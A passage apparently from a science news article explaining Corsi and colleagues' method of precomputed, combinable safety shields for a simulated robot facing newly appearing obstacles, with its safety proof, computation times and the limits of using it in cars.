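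Their own method handles rules that change, such as "avoid these obstacles" when new obstacles keep coming into view. A simulated robot sees a small square around itself, divided into at least 400 cells. Before the robot moves, the program computes a shield for an obstacle in each cell. As obstacles appear, the program combines the matching shields and removes deadlocks. Preparing a separate shield for every possible arrangement of obstacles would take 2⁴⁰⁰ computations even on the coarsest grid.

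The robot also treats everything beyond its view as forbidden. If the new shield has no safe action for the robot's current position, the old one stays in use. Corsi and colleagues prove that, under these rules, the robot always has a safe action and never hits anything, provided that all obstacles are stationary. It may still get stuck, as it did in some simulations.

Traffic violates the main condition of this proof. An old shield remains valid while a van is parked, but it may be useless once the van pulls out. Computation time is another obstacle to using the method in a car. Preparation took between about 3 and 19 minutes, depending on the grid, which is acceptable before a drive. The combination step was up to five times faster than computing a new shield, but still took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, while the robot's model advances in steps of a tenth of a second.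 Until the new shield is ready, the car has only the old one to protect it, and at 50 km/h it covers 28 metres in two seconds.
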